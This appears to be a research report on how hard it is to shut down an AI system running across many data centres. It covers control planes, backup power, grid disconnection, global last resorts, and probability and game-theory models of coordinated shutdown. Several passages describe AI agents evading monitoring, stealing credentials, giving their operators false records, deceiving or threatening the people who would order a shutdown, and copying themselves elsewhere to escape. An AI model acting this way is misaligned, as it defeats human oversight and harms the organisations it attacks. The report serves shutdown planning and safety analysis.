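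The remaining sites also need enough capacity to take over the work. If ten equal sites are each 70% busy and one fails, the other nine have to run at 78%, which is manageable. If they were already 95% busy, they would need about 106% of their capacity, so some users would have to wait or get an error message. The control plane can start replacement copies only if chips are free.

A site can also lose contact with the control plane while its power and its connection to users still work. Operators often let such a site keep following its last instructions, because otherwise a fault in the control software could shut down a healthy service. If the company then ordered every copy to stop, the order would not reach that site until the connection returned. Decoupled DiLoCo similarly argues that training should put continued operation ahead of keeping every copy identical when parts fail or lose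 contact.

A network can also divide a single copy of a model among distant machines. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested this for their company, Spheroid Labs. They divided a model into blocks and placed one on each of three machines connected over the public internet. In their speed tests, this arrangement could handle models of up to 51 billion weights. Each answer has to pass through every block, so switching off one machine interrupts the service unless another machine has the same block. This makes such a network easier to interrupt than one with a complete copy at every site.

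### Switching off one site in ten

The table shows the likely result of switching off one of ten equal sites. In the first three cases, one company operates all ten. In the last, each site has a different owner.

| Arrangement | Immediate effect | What happens at the other nine | Who can stop the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | The whole run stalls | They wait, or resume with about 90% of the compute once the software drops the missing site | The operator |
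| Asynchronous training, such as Decoupled DiLoCo | The run loses about 10% of its compute | They continue without a pause | The operator |
| Serving with failover | Requests in progress at that site fail | They take over its users, more slowly if capacity is short | The operator |
| Network with no coordinator | The network loses one contributor | They continue, and new contributors may join | Each owner separately |

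Shutting down one site has much effect on the others only in synchronous training, and the effect may not last long. In their simulations of elastic software, Douillard, Rush and colleagues assumed that regrouping takes tens of seconds. In the other arrangements, a partial shutdown mostly reduces speed or capacity. But if one company operates all the sites, it can still send them a single order.

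A network with no coordinator has nobody to send that order. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines would assign tasks among themselves and check each other's work with cryptographic proofs. Anyone could join without permission. If a machine failed, the others would reorganise, accept a replacement and give it the information it needed. An authority could shut down the machines it found, but there would be no central server to seize and no company to instruct. People who work on decentralised AI have recognised the problem, but as of 2025 they had no clear solution.

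To reach that point, a network would have to work without two kinds of central control. One is technical, such as a server that combines everyone's updates. The other is organisational, such as a company that decides who takes part and what each machine does. Even the newest projects depend on some central parts.

Covenant-72B came closest on the organisational side, because anyone with suitable hardware could join. However, a program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which to use in each round. Participants exchanged these updates through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare. Stopping the validator or closing those accounts would probably have interrupted the run, though participants might have been able to agree on replacements.

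*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* deals with part of the technical side by using "gossip", in which machines mix their weights with those of a few others and the results gradually spread. This replaces calculating an exact average over all the machines. Delays and lost connections make the result less precise but need not stop the training. The researchers tested the method on models of up to about a billion weights, far smaller than Covenant-72B.

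BlockTrain's design allows either a coordinator or a group of peers to combine the updates, but its shared training test used a coordinator. Toth and Oprisa also simulated machines that respond late or not at all. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the model was practically as good as with all of them. At 22%, it was clearly worse but had still learned something. Learning failed completely only when no updates arrived. The simulation ran on a single chip with a small model, so it is weak evidence about large networks, but it suggests that an authority might have to remove most of the participants to stop such a network from improving its model.

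Such networks would also need far more hardware to compete with large developers. Kryś and colleagues note that Folding@home, a scientific computing project run on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. They warn that AI places different demands on hardware, so this number doesn't translate directly into training capacity.

The Covenant team has published the weights of its finished model and several earlier versions under a licence that lets anyone use them. Shutting down the training network now would therefore not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

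## The means of stopping a system, from software to the power supply

People who want to stop a harmful AI system have several options before they cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, lists six of them in order, from steps that can affect a single agent or model to steps that affect whole buildings and everyone who uses them. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. The list covers US data centres that serve finished models, not those that train them.

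The steps and actors in this table come from Colgan and colleagues. The last column applies them to a hypothetical company that runs one system at ten sites.

| Step | Who acts | What it stops | With ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Nothing by itself | One monitoring system can cover all ten |
| Voluntary disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | One agent's or customer's access | One command per account |
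| Model-level shutdown | Developer | Every copy the developer manages | One command per control plane |
| Facility-level shutdown | Data-centre operator | Some or all computers in a building | Ten separate actions |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, colocation operator | The site's contact with the outside | Every connection at every site |
| Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | The site's outside power supply | Ten disconnections, with backup power at each site |

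### Stopping the system through software

The other steps depend on monitoring to detect the problem, though monitoring alone does not stop a system. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that an AI "security guard" monitors the text in which the company's models work through a problem, known as their chains of thought. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic response would save the time it takes a person to read an alert and find a manager with the authority to act. It would also interrupt harmless work after a false alarm and do nothing if the monitor missed the danger.

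Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring. An agent might hide its activity, or the people monitoring it might not watch carefully enough. Extra sites make little difference to monitoring if they all send their records to the same place. Monitoring is harder when a customer runs the model on its own machines, because the developer may receive no records from them.

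The most precise response is to take away the agent's access. An agent identifies itself to other computers with credentials, such as passwords or tokens (strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password). The developer or cloud provider can cancel these, or block the agent's network traffic, without disturbing other customers. An account usually works across all of a company's sites, so cancelling it ends the agent's access to all of them at about the same time. But some tokens keep working after they are cancelled, until they expire, because the services that accept them do not check with the issuer each time.

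Nobody can cancel a credential they don't know about, and according to Colgan and colleagues, agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. If an agent steals passwords from 300 organisations, the developer cannot reset them, so each organisation has to discover the theft and change its own. The amount of work depends on what the agent has done, not on whether it ran at one site or ten.

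A model-level shutdown ends every copy that the developer manages. It is less precise than cancelling an account because it also interrupts customers unconnected to the harm. If all ten sites share a control plane, one command is enough. Colgan and colleagues warn that the shutdown might fail because copies are already running on infrastructure that the developer doesn't control.

A shared control plane also gives an attacker a single target. Colgan and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown order. If one control plane runs all ten sites, a single break-in could disable the fastest way of stopping them, and staff would have to go to each building. A company could give each site independent controls, but then it could not stop all ten with one command.

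### Switching off the building or its network

If the software measures fail, the data-centre operator can switch off the machines. In a colocation data centre, several companies keep their own computers in one building, and the operator provides power, cooling and security. The operator may not have the passwords to a customer's computers, but it controls the electrical circuits that supply them, so it can cut the power to one customer's racks and leave the rest of the building running.

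Many computer rooms also have an emergency switch, intended mainly for fires, that cuts the power between the backup batteries and the computers. It stops the whole room at once, whereas backup power can keep the computers running after the grid connection is cut. Using the switch requires physical access or the cooperation of someone in the building.

Someone has to repeat a facility-level shutdown at every site, and until all the sites are off, failover may move the work to those still running. An operator that controls its buildings' electrical equipment from a central control room could shut them down faster, but would again be relying on software. Colgan and colleagues warn that an operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal, but would take time.

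Authorities could instead isolate a site by making other companies cut its network connections. They would have to deal with the colocation operator, the transit providers that carry traffic between networks, and the internet exchanges where networks connect. An isolated system could not reach its victims or copy itself to another site. Other customers in the building might lose their connections too.

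Cutting a system off from the network only works if every connection is blocked. Large data centres usually have several cables, which belong to different companies and enter the building at different points, so that damage in one place does not take the site offline. A company with four outside connections at each of ten sites would have 40 for the authorities to block. If the sites also have private links to each other, one open connection could carry traffic for all ten, and blocking the other 39 might only slow the system down. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers to order such blocking are ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

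### What happens when the grid power goes off

A utility can disconnect a data centre by opening the circuit breakers on its supply lines, but backup power normally keeps the computers running. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over immediately. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes these systems in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). Some data centres have large UPS units that each support 2 to 5 MW, while others have small units of 3 to 4 kW in individual racks. Both kinds use batteries, which are meant to last only through a short disturbance or until a generator starts. Another design uses a heavy spinning flywheel, which keeps producing electricity while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

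Once the generators are running, the site can operate only as long as it has fuel. Many operators store enough diesel for one or two days at full load and arrange for deliveries if an outage lasts longer. Large diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 100 MW would use about 25,000 litres an hour, or 600,000 litres a day, which is around 20 tanker lorries. An authority that could stop the deliveries would be fairly sure of shutting the site down eventually, but might have to wait a day or more. The operator could also make the fuel last about twice as long by switching off half the machines.

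Backup generators are common at data centres. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group critical of the industry's growth, says in Potomac Local's *AI's Growing Power Bill* (2025) that Virginia has permitted more than 9,000 diesel generators, mostly in two counties. An operator might leave chips used only for training without generators, since a training run can resume from a saved state after a power cut. But a site that serves paying customers around the clock has a strong reason to buy full backup.

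In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, which left more grid electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Wellinghoff, Baclig and Kaun (2026), in *The AI boom could shift diesel generators from backup to everyday use*, warn that such use could become routine. They work for Inlyte Energy, a battery company that would benefit from a move away from diesel. If they are right, operators will have more practice at running without the grid and better arrangements for refuelling, so cutting the grid connection will be even less likely to stop a site quickly.

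Some sites don't need the public grid. T&D World's *Report Examines Impact of AI Growth on U.S. Power Network* describes a growing interest in gas plants at data centres, including "island-moded" ones that run separately from it. Some developers plan to use their own plant only until they get a grid connection, and others plan to use it permanently. To shut down a fully off-grid site, the authorities would have to go to the operator or the company that supplies the gas. A large gas plant usually keeps little fuel on site, so closing the pipeline's valve could stop it sooner than a fuel blockade would stop a diesel site.

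On-site power can also fail without any action by the authorities. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik reports the experiences of more than three dozen power experts with AI data centres. Several said that cranks had broken off small gas engines, and one said that turbines at xAI's Colossus site had developed cracks. Training causes particular strain because all the chips raise and lower their power use together. A system already in service would probably strain its generators less, so a breakdown is not a reliable way to stop it.

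### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. They most likely mean the events of 10 July 2024 and 22 July 2026 in Northern Virginia, which are the best documented. A similar event took place there on 17 February 2025.

NERC's review of the 2024 event is more precise than the account from the National Laboratory of the Rockies. NERC traces the fault to a failed lightning arrestor, a device that protects a power line against surges, and mentions no lightning strike. Several automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

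The 1,500 MW of demand left the grid without any utility cutting it off. Many of the data centres were set to stay on backup power after three voltage dips within about a minute, until someone reconnected them to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW left at the third dip and did not return for hours.

The 2026 event was more than twice as large. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800 MW, the largest experienced by PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a power line out of service at 7:56 in the morning, and the low voltage from the fault made 2,970 MW of data centres switch to backup power. The loss of so much demand pushed the grid voltage up, which made another 1,099 MW disconnect.

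These events are good evidence that backup power works at many large sites at once, and the 2024 event shows that it can last for hours. The events don't show how the sites would cope with a deliberate cut lasting several days, because the operators could reconnect to the grid whenever they were ready, and nobody tried to stop the generators or block fuel deliveries.

### What a sudden disconnection does to the grid

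Power stations must always produce as much electricity as customers use. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a power station, but not for losing this much demand at once. NERC compares such an event to a large nuclear plant starting up without warning, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

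The effects so far have been manageable. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports the voltage. DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* makes this sound more dangerous than NERC does. NERC found that neither the frequency nor the voltage threatened the grid, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grow.

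In July 2026 the PJM grid lost nearly 4% of its demand and saw large swings in voltage and frequency. Its operators told power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance back within the permitted limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow. The grid coped with a sudden loss of about three times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database. The risk to the grid is therefore a weak argument against disconnecting a single campus in an emergency, although a loss of the same size could do more harm on a smaller grid.

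The location of the sites affects the grid more than their number. The five largest AI sites have a combined capacity of about 4,400 MW, slightly more than Northern Virginia lost in one morning, but they are in different parts of the United States. Disconnecting all five would probably strain the grid less than disconnecting the same capacity in one county. Shutting down many sites in one region can also change the voltage enough to push other data centres onto backup power, as the second wave in 2026 showed. Power Magazine blames this on the industry's habit of copying designs across campuses, which makes sites react to a disturbance in the same way at the same time.

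An authority could reduce these effects by disconnecting sites one after another and warning the power stations first. But a gradual shutdown would give the system more time at the sites still running. It would also involve many separate connections. According to Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, the 1,500 MW lost in the 2024 event came from about 60 points of demand at 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 MW. A utility can operate many circuit breakers remotely, but it would first have to work out which of them supplied the harmful system.

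NERC warns that when the sites reconnect, a large amount of demand returning too quickly can unbalance the grid again. It recommends that grid operators agree in advance with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to propose its first binding standards for data centres by the end of the year. Rules on how well data centres must tolerate changes in voltage should follow in 2027. These rules would make sites less likely to disconnect from the grid during a brief fault, but backup power would still start if a utility deliberately cut the supply.

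### When a power cut would help

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in what they call a middle-range scenario, where a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware. They argue that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a worse emergency, and that the companies involved could deal with a milder one themselves.

In one scenario, a medium-sized firm uses an AI agent for commercial hacking work. The firm has licensed a model from its developer, adapted it, and put it on rented computers in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The firm notices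 nothing, because the agent supplies it with false records.

In this example the colocation operator could still cut the circuits to the firm's racks, which would be faster and more precise than disconnecting the whole building. A utility would only need to act if the operator refused or couldn't be reached. Its power cut would also cut off the operator's other customers, or at least force them onto generators, while the agent continued on the same backup power. The harm builds up over weeks, so a power cut that took two days to stop the agent could still prevent much of it, as long as someone kept the site from refuelling its generators.

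A power cut would become relevant only if the earlier steps failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has compromised the developer's systems, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could deliberately cause these failures together by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. The failures may therefore be linked, so having six possible steps gives less protection against such a system than against an ordinary fault.

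Even so, Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They consider a court order the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies won't act voluntarily. But Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court-ordered disconnection took effect. Colgan and colleagues also accept that some agents seem able to re-establish themselves quickly on other machines, which their analysis assumes the agent cannot do.

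That assumption matters more as the number of sites grows. If the firm in the example had rented machines from three colocation companies in different states, a utility would have to find and disconnect all three sites, probably with the help of two other utilities. The agent could keep running if just one site stayed on. Colgan and colleagues also note that the sites that could run such an agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

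### Last resorts against a system spread around the world

If copies of a dangerous system were running in many countries, nobody could disconnect them building by building. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who thinks that stopping a system in one building could be "trivially easy", examines this much harder case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers three extreme measures that one country could in principle take quickly and without others' consent. In what he describes as preliminary work, he concludes that none of the three is reliable and that all of them could do great damage to people who depend on the same technology.

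One way to stop a system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion can cause damaging currents in power lines and electronic equipment over a wide area. In 1962 a US test 400 km above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. How many computers a pulse would disable is hard to predict, because walls and metal casings provide some protection. Several explosions would be needed to reach data centres on different continents. The pulses could also disable power grids and hospitals, and another nuclear-armed country might mistake the explosions for an attack.

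Another way to stop a system is to shut down the internet. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, says in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that this is the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works. Vermeer's assessment gives reasons to doubt that even this would work. No single organisation runs the internet, so a government would have to disrupt thousands of separate networks or the systems that direct traffic between them. Copies of the AI system inside a data centre could keep running and resume their activities when the connections returned. In the meantime, the shutdown would disrupt payments, hospitals and the communications of the people trying to find those copies.

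The remaining option is to build a specialised AI system that finds the dangerous one and disables it. This could be more precise than the other two, since it would not have to shut down the equipment that everyone else uses. But it would have to break into computers in many countries, work at least as fast as its target, and leave legitimate programs alone. It could also get out of control. A government would have to build and test it before the emergency, without knowing exactly what kind of system it would have to disable.

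Vermeer's three options apply only when ordinary measures can no longer stop a system. For cases where regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in resilience, which means limiting in advance what an AI system could attack. For example, a hospital that can run its essential equipment without the internet would be safer from a hostile AI system and would suffer less if a government shut down the internet to stop one.

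## Why acting at every site in time is a coordination problem

The harm from missing one site depends on whether the system can restore itself. Suppose a faulty system runs at ten sites, each site causes a tenth of the harm, and a copy stays off once someone shuts it down. Missing one site then leaves 10% of the harm, and stopping only seven still removes 70%. This holds only if the remaining sites don't take over the work of the stopped ones, either because failover is off or because they are already at capacity.

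Now suppose any surviving copy can restart the others, perhaps because it has the weights and the passwords to the machines. Stopping nine of the ten sites then only interrupts the system. The outcome depends on when people stop the last site and whether they miss one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the other components depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too. It adds that distribution does not make a system inherently uncontrollable, because good monitoring and shutdown procedures can cover all the parts. People have to judge those procedures by whether anything keeps running afterwards, rather than by whether each part has a switch.

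### How the number of sites affects the odds and the time

The numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose the staff at each site have a 99% chance of stopping the AI system there by a deadline, and that success at one site does not affect the chances at another. The chance that all n sites stop in time is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.90 for 10 sites and 0.61 for 50.

The time needed also grows with the number of sites. Suppose that staff at all the sites start work at once, and that the time to stop a site follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes. In this distribution most sites stop fairly soon and a few take much longer. With ten sites still running, the average wait until one of them stops is 30/10 = 3 minutes. With nine left, the next wait averages 30/9, or about 3.3 minutes, and so on until the last site, which takes another 30 minutes by itself.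 Adding up these waits gives

average time until the last site stops = 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) minutes

Shutting down all ten sites takes about 88 minutes on average. Half are off after only 19 minutes, so most of the time is spent waiting for the slowest few.

| Number of sites | Average share of sites that stop by the deadline | Chance that every site stops by the deadline | Average time until the last site stops |
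|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 88 minutes |
| 50 | 99% | 61% | 135 minutes |

If stopped sites stay off, the second column applies, and it doesn't change with the number of sites. If the system can restore itself, the last two columns apply. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 50 sites, staff could fail at any one site only about once in 5,000 attempts, compared with once in 100 if there were only one site.

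The two calculations describe the same case if the deadline is 138 minutes after the order, because each site then has a 99% chance of stopping in time. The average time for all sites to stop grows slowly as sites are added, reaching about 204 minutes for 500 sites. But the chance of all 500 stopping within 138 minutes would be less than 1%.

The averages also assume that a site stays off while staff work on the others. With two sites, the average time until both are off is 45 minutes. If a copy still running at one site can restart the other after 10 minutes on average, staff will often have to stop the same site again, and the average doubles to 90 minutes. Preventing restarts can therefore save as much time as stopping sites faster.

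*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while a system runs only in data centres, and much more difficult once the system has spread to machines such as personal computers. Even with an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 1,000 computers, the chance of stopping them all is about 1 in 23,000.

All of this assumes that the staff know about every site. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical engineer at OpenAI trying to shut that model down. The engineer would have to switch off ChatGPT and several separate services for software developers, then persuade Microsoft to switch off the copies it ran itself. Both companies probably had other copies in internal experiments that nobody had listed systematically. If there is a 5% chance that the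 list omits a copy, the chance of a complete shutdown can't exceed 95%, however reliable the switches are. With ten known sites, the chance of a complete shutdown falls from 90% to 86%.

### What a shared control plane changes

A company that runs all the sites through one control plane can stop them with a single command. Suppose that this command has a 99% chance of working, and that it reaches either every site or none. The chance of a complete shutdown is then 99%, whether there are ten sites or fifty. With a separate, independent attempt at each site, each with a 99% chance of working, it would be about 90% for ten sites and 61% for fifty.

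A command sent through the control plane can also fail at every site at once, leaving all 50 running. Staff acting separately at each site will almost never leave more than a few running. If stopped sites stay off, both methods stop the same number of sites on average, but the control plane carries a 1% risk of stopping none.

If the command fails, the company can still send staff to each site. If they have time to act before the deadline and the same 99% chance of success at each site, the overall chance of a complete shutdown rises to 99.9% for ten sites and 99.6% for fifty. This extra protection depends on the two methods failing for different reasons. It disappears if the doors use the same login system as the control plane, or if staff see false readings and believe the machines are already off.

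A figure like 99% might describe how often the command works in ordinary accidents. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a hostile AI system could make several safeguards fail together. Multiplying the separate chances of failure would then greatly understate the danger.

Many arrangements fall between one control plane for all sites and a separate switch at each. Suppose five companies each run ten sites, and each company has a 99% chance of stopping all of its sites. The chance that all 50 sites stop is 0.99⁵, or 95%. Ten sites run by ten separate operators, each also with a 99% chance, have only a 90% chance of all stopping, because more separate commands have to succeed even though there are fewer buildings.

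### How realistic the assumptions are

An average of 30 minutes may be optimistic if the sites belong to different companies. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, suggests that it could take hours, days or longer to reach the right people at another company and persuade them to shut a system down, but it gives no data for this. If each site took five hours on average, the last of ten would take more than 14 hours.

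The exponential distribution is also a convenience. It implies that a site still running two hours after the order will need only another 30 minutes on average, the same as when the order was given. In reality, a long delay often means that something is wrong, such as an operator refusing to act. In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, a paper based on a 2000 talk, Halpern has similar doubts about applying this distribution to computer failures. He writes that it may describe how individual components fail, but that computers also crash for other reasons, such as faulty software. If nine sites stop within ten minutes and the tenth operator goes to court, the legal dispute determines how long the shutdown takes.

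Even without a shared control plane, the sites are unlikely to be fully independent. A public holiday or a telephone outage might slow the response everywhere. If all 50 sites took the same time as each other, and that time averaged 30 minutes, the last site would also take 30 minutes on average. Assuming independence may therefore overstate the delay at the slowest site, and it ignores the risk that one cause delays them all.

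### The coordinated attack problem

When several companies run the sites, each may want to know what the others will do before it acts. The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, is a simple model of this difficulty from computer science. Two divisions of an army are on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can only communicate by messenger, and the messenger might get lost or captured. Neither will attack without being certain that the other will too.

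General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. So B sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B received the plan, but B doesn't know whether the confirmation got through. A would have to confirm the confirmation, and then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some exchange of messages were just long enough to make the attack safe. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general would have to attack even if that message got lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn, until there are none left. But without any messages, B would not know about the attack.

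Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain this result in terms of what the generals know about each other's knowledge. Let φ be a fact, such as "both generals are attacking". They write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if this continues without end:

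Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

They prove that in any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. They also prove that if messages can always fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. The generals don't attack without messages, so a plan that guarantees they will never attack alone also guarantees that they will never attack. Each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge, but *Common knowledge revisited* notes that common knowledge requires each participant to learn infinitely many new facts.

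Reliable messages don't fully solve the problem if their delivery time is uncertain. Suppose a message takes either no time or exactly one minute to arrive, and doesn't include the time it was sent. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another minute, so the generals never reach common knowledge. A shared clock removes this difficulty if the message includes the time it was sent and everyone knows that it arrives within a minute. Its contents become common knowledge once that minute has passed.

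A shutdown can work even if the sites stop at slightly different times. If a surviving copy takes at least ten minutes to restart another site, the sites only need to stop within ten minutes of each other. Halpern and Moses define a weaker kind of common knowledge for actions that must happen within a fixed interval, and a network that delivers every message within a known range of times can provide it. But if messages may get lost, the generals cannot guarantee that when one attacks, the other will ever join.

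### Why operators need less certainty than generals

The result for generals applies only loosely to data centres, because an operator that stops alone usually loses much less than a general who attacks alone. The operator loses some income and annoys its customers, but it can start its machines again later. It can stop as soon as it receives the warning, then keep contacting the others until they confirm that they have stopped. A lost message may delay the others, but it doesn't make the first operator's decision a mistake.

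Operators can also accept a high probability of success instead of a guarantee. Halpern and Moses suggest that real generals could probably do the same. They say it is straightforward to design a plan in which, if one general attacks, the other very likely will too, provided the chance of losing a message is known. For example, if an operator sends the same warning over three channels that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three will fail once in a thousand attempts on average.

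Real failure rates are harder to estimate. As Halpern notes, computer networks often lose messages because of congestion, and the probability of congestion is extremely difficult to characterise. An emergency that prompts thousands of people to call each other could also overload all three channels at once. A harmful AI system might block the messages on purpose.

A system that controls some of the sites might also send false confirmations. Computer scientists study this as the Byzantine agreement problem, in which some soldiers in a group are traitors who may lie. The loyal soldiers can be sure of reaching the same decision only if fewer than a third of the group are traitors, so a group of ten can have at most three. Digital signatures can relax this limit. But even if all the honest operators agreed to shut down, the compromised sites could keep running.

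One operator stopping alone can still be dangerous if that warns the system. In a fictional example from Second Thoughts, AI agents notice that their developer has shut down some of their machines. They conclude that they need to hide better, so they move to computers outside the developer's control. If a real system could react like this, the operators would be in nearly the same position as the generals, because an operator that stopped too early could ruin the chance of a joint shutdown.

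### When stopping alone is costly

Game theory can show how confident an operator needs to be that the others will also stop. Suppose two companies each run one site of a self-restoring system. A company loses 2 if it stops its site, and each company loses 10 if the harm continues. The harm ends only if both stop. The table shows one company's total loss.

| Its choice | If the other stops | If the other keeps running |
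|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 12 |
| Keep running | 10 | 10 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Both companies do best if both stop. But a company that expects the other to keep running is better off running too, since it would otherwise bear the losses from stopping and still suffer the harm. Both companies could therefore keep running even though neither wants that result.

Let q be the probability that the other company stops. The expected loss from stopping is 2 + 10 × (1 − q), while the loss from not stopping is always 10. Stopping therefore gives the lower expected loss if q is above 0.2.

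With ten companies, the chance that all nine others stop has to be above 0.2. If they decide independently, this means

q⁹ > 0.2, so q > 0.84

A company that thought each of the others was 80% likely to stop would keep running, because the chance of all nine others stopping would be only 13%. With 50 companies, it would stop only if it thought each of the others was at least about 97% likely to stop.

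Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested a similar game in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Players chose one of seven levels of effort, and were paid according to their own choice and the lowest choice in the group. Everyone would have earned the most if they had all chosen the highest level, but in large groups the choices quickly fell towards the lowest. Other experiments have had mixed results, and small groups tend to do better than large ones. The players in the 1990 experiments couldn't discuss their choices, so the findings give reason to expect that many data-centre operators would struggle to coordinate if they couldn't communicate, but they are weak evidence about operators who can telephone each other.

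The required confidence also depends on how much a joint effort achieves. *One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment in which players got back twice what they had put in if everyone contributed. If anyone did not, those who had contributed lost everything they had put in. A player in that game should contribute only if the chance that everyone else will is above 0.5. In the data-centre example, the threshold is only 0.2 because ending the harm is worth five times what a site loses by stopping.

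### What happens if the game changes

In the basic game, stopping is a single, final decision, but a company can often try it for a short time. Suppose a company loses 2 by staying off for a full day, or about 0.08 for an hour. It could stop for an hour, see whether the others followed, and restart if they didn't. With two companies, the trial would be worthwhile if the other had more than about a 1% chance of following. With ten, each of the others would need about a 60% chance of following, instead of the 84% needed when the decision is final. A short trial is therefore a good way to start a joint shutdown, as long as stopping alone doesn't warn the system and the others can respond within the hour.

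A company may also lose more by stopping alone than by stopping with the others, because its customers can move to a competitor that is still running. If it loses 4 by stopping alone but only 2 by stopping with everyone else, the chance that all the others stop has to be above one third for stopping to be worthwhile. With ten companies, each of the other nine would have to stop with a probability of about 0.89.

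The basic game also assumes that the companies suffer the harm themselves. If the victims are mostly outsiders, continued harm might cost each company only 1. A company would then have no financial reason to spend 2 on stopping, even if it were certain that the others would stop. Better communication would not solve this, because the problem would no longer be a lack of trust between companies.

Companies' incentives change if stopped sites stay off and each stop removes part of the harm. In an example with ten companies, each stop reduces the harm to every company by 1 but costs the company that stops 2. Each company saves money by continuing to run, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Economists call this free-riding. If there are two companies and each stop reduces the harm to each by 5, both should stop without waiting for the other. A large group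 of operators can therefore have less reason to shut down a system that is technically easier to shut down.

In the basic game, a fine of more than 2 for not stopping would make stopping the better choice for each company, whatever the others did. Companies could also make binding promises to each other. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses promises to match the lowest contribution anyone else makes, and finds that they can overcome a lack of trust in games where the lowest contribution decides the result. For a shutdown, each company would promise to stop if all the others did. Such a promise only helps if the companies can check that the others have stopped.

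### Hesitation before the order

All of these calculations start from the point where people already agree that the system is dangerous, but the evidence may be ambiguous. An unexpected request for more computing power might be the first sign of an AI agent trying to spread, or it might come from a badly written program.

Suppose the danger is real with probability p. If it isn't, stopping still costs 2 but prevents nothing. With the same costs as before, stopping is worthwhile for a single operator if p is above 0.2. With several operators, p multiplied by the chance that all the others stop has to be above 0.2. An operator that is less sure of the danger therefore needs more confidence that the others will stop. If it sees a 50% chance of real danger, it needs a 40% chance that everyone else will stop. With ten operators, each of the other nine would have to stop with a probability of about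 0.90.

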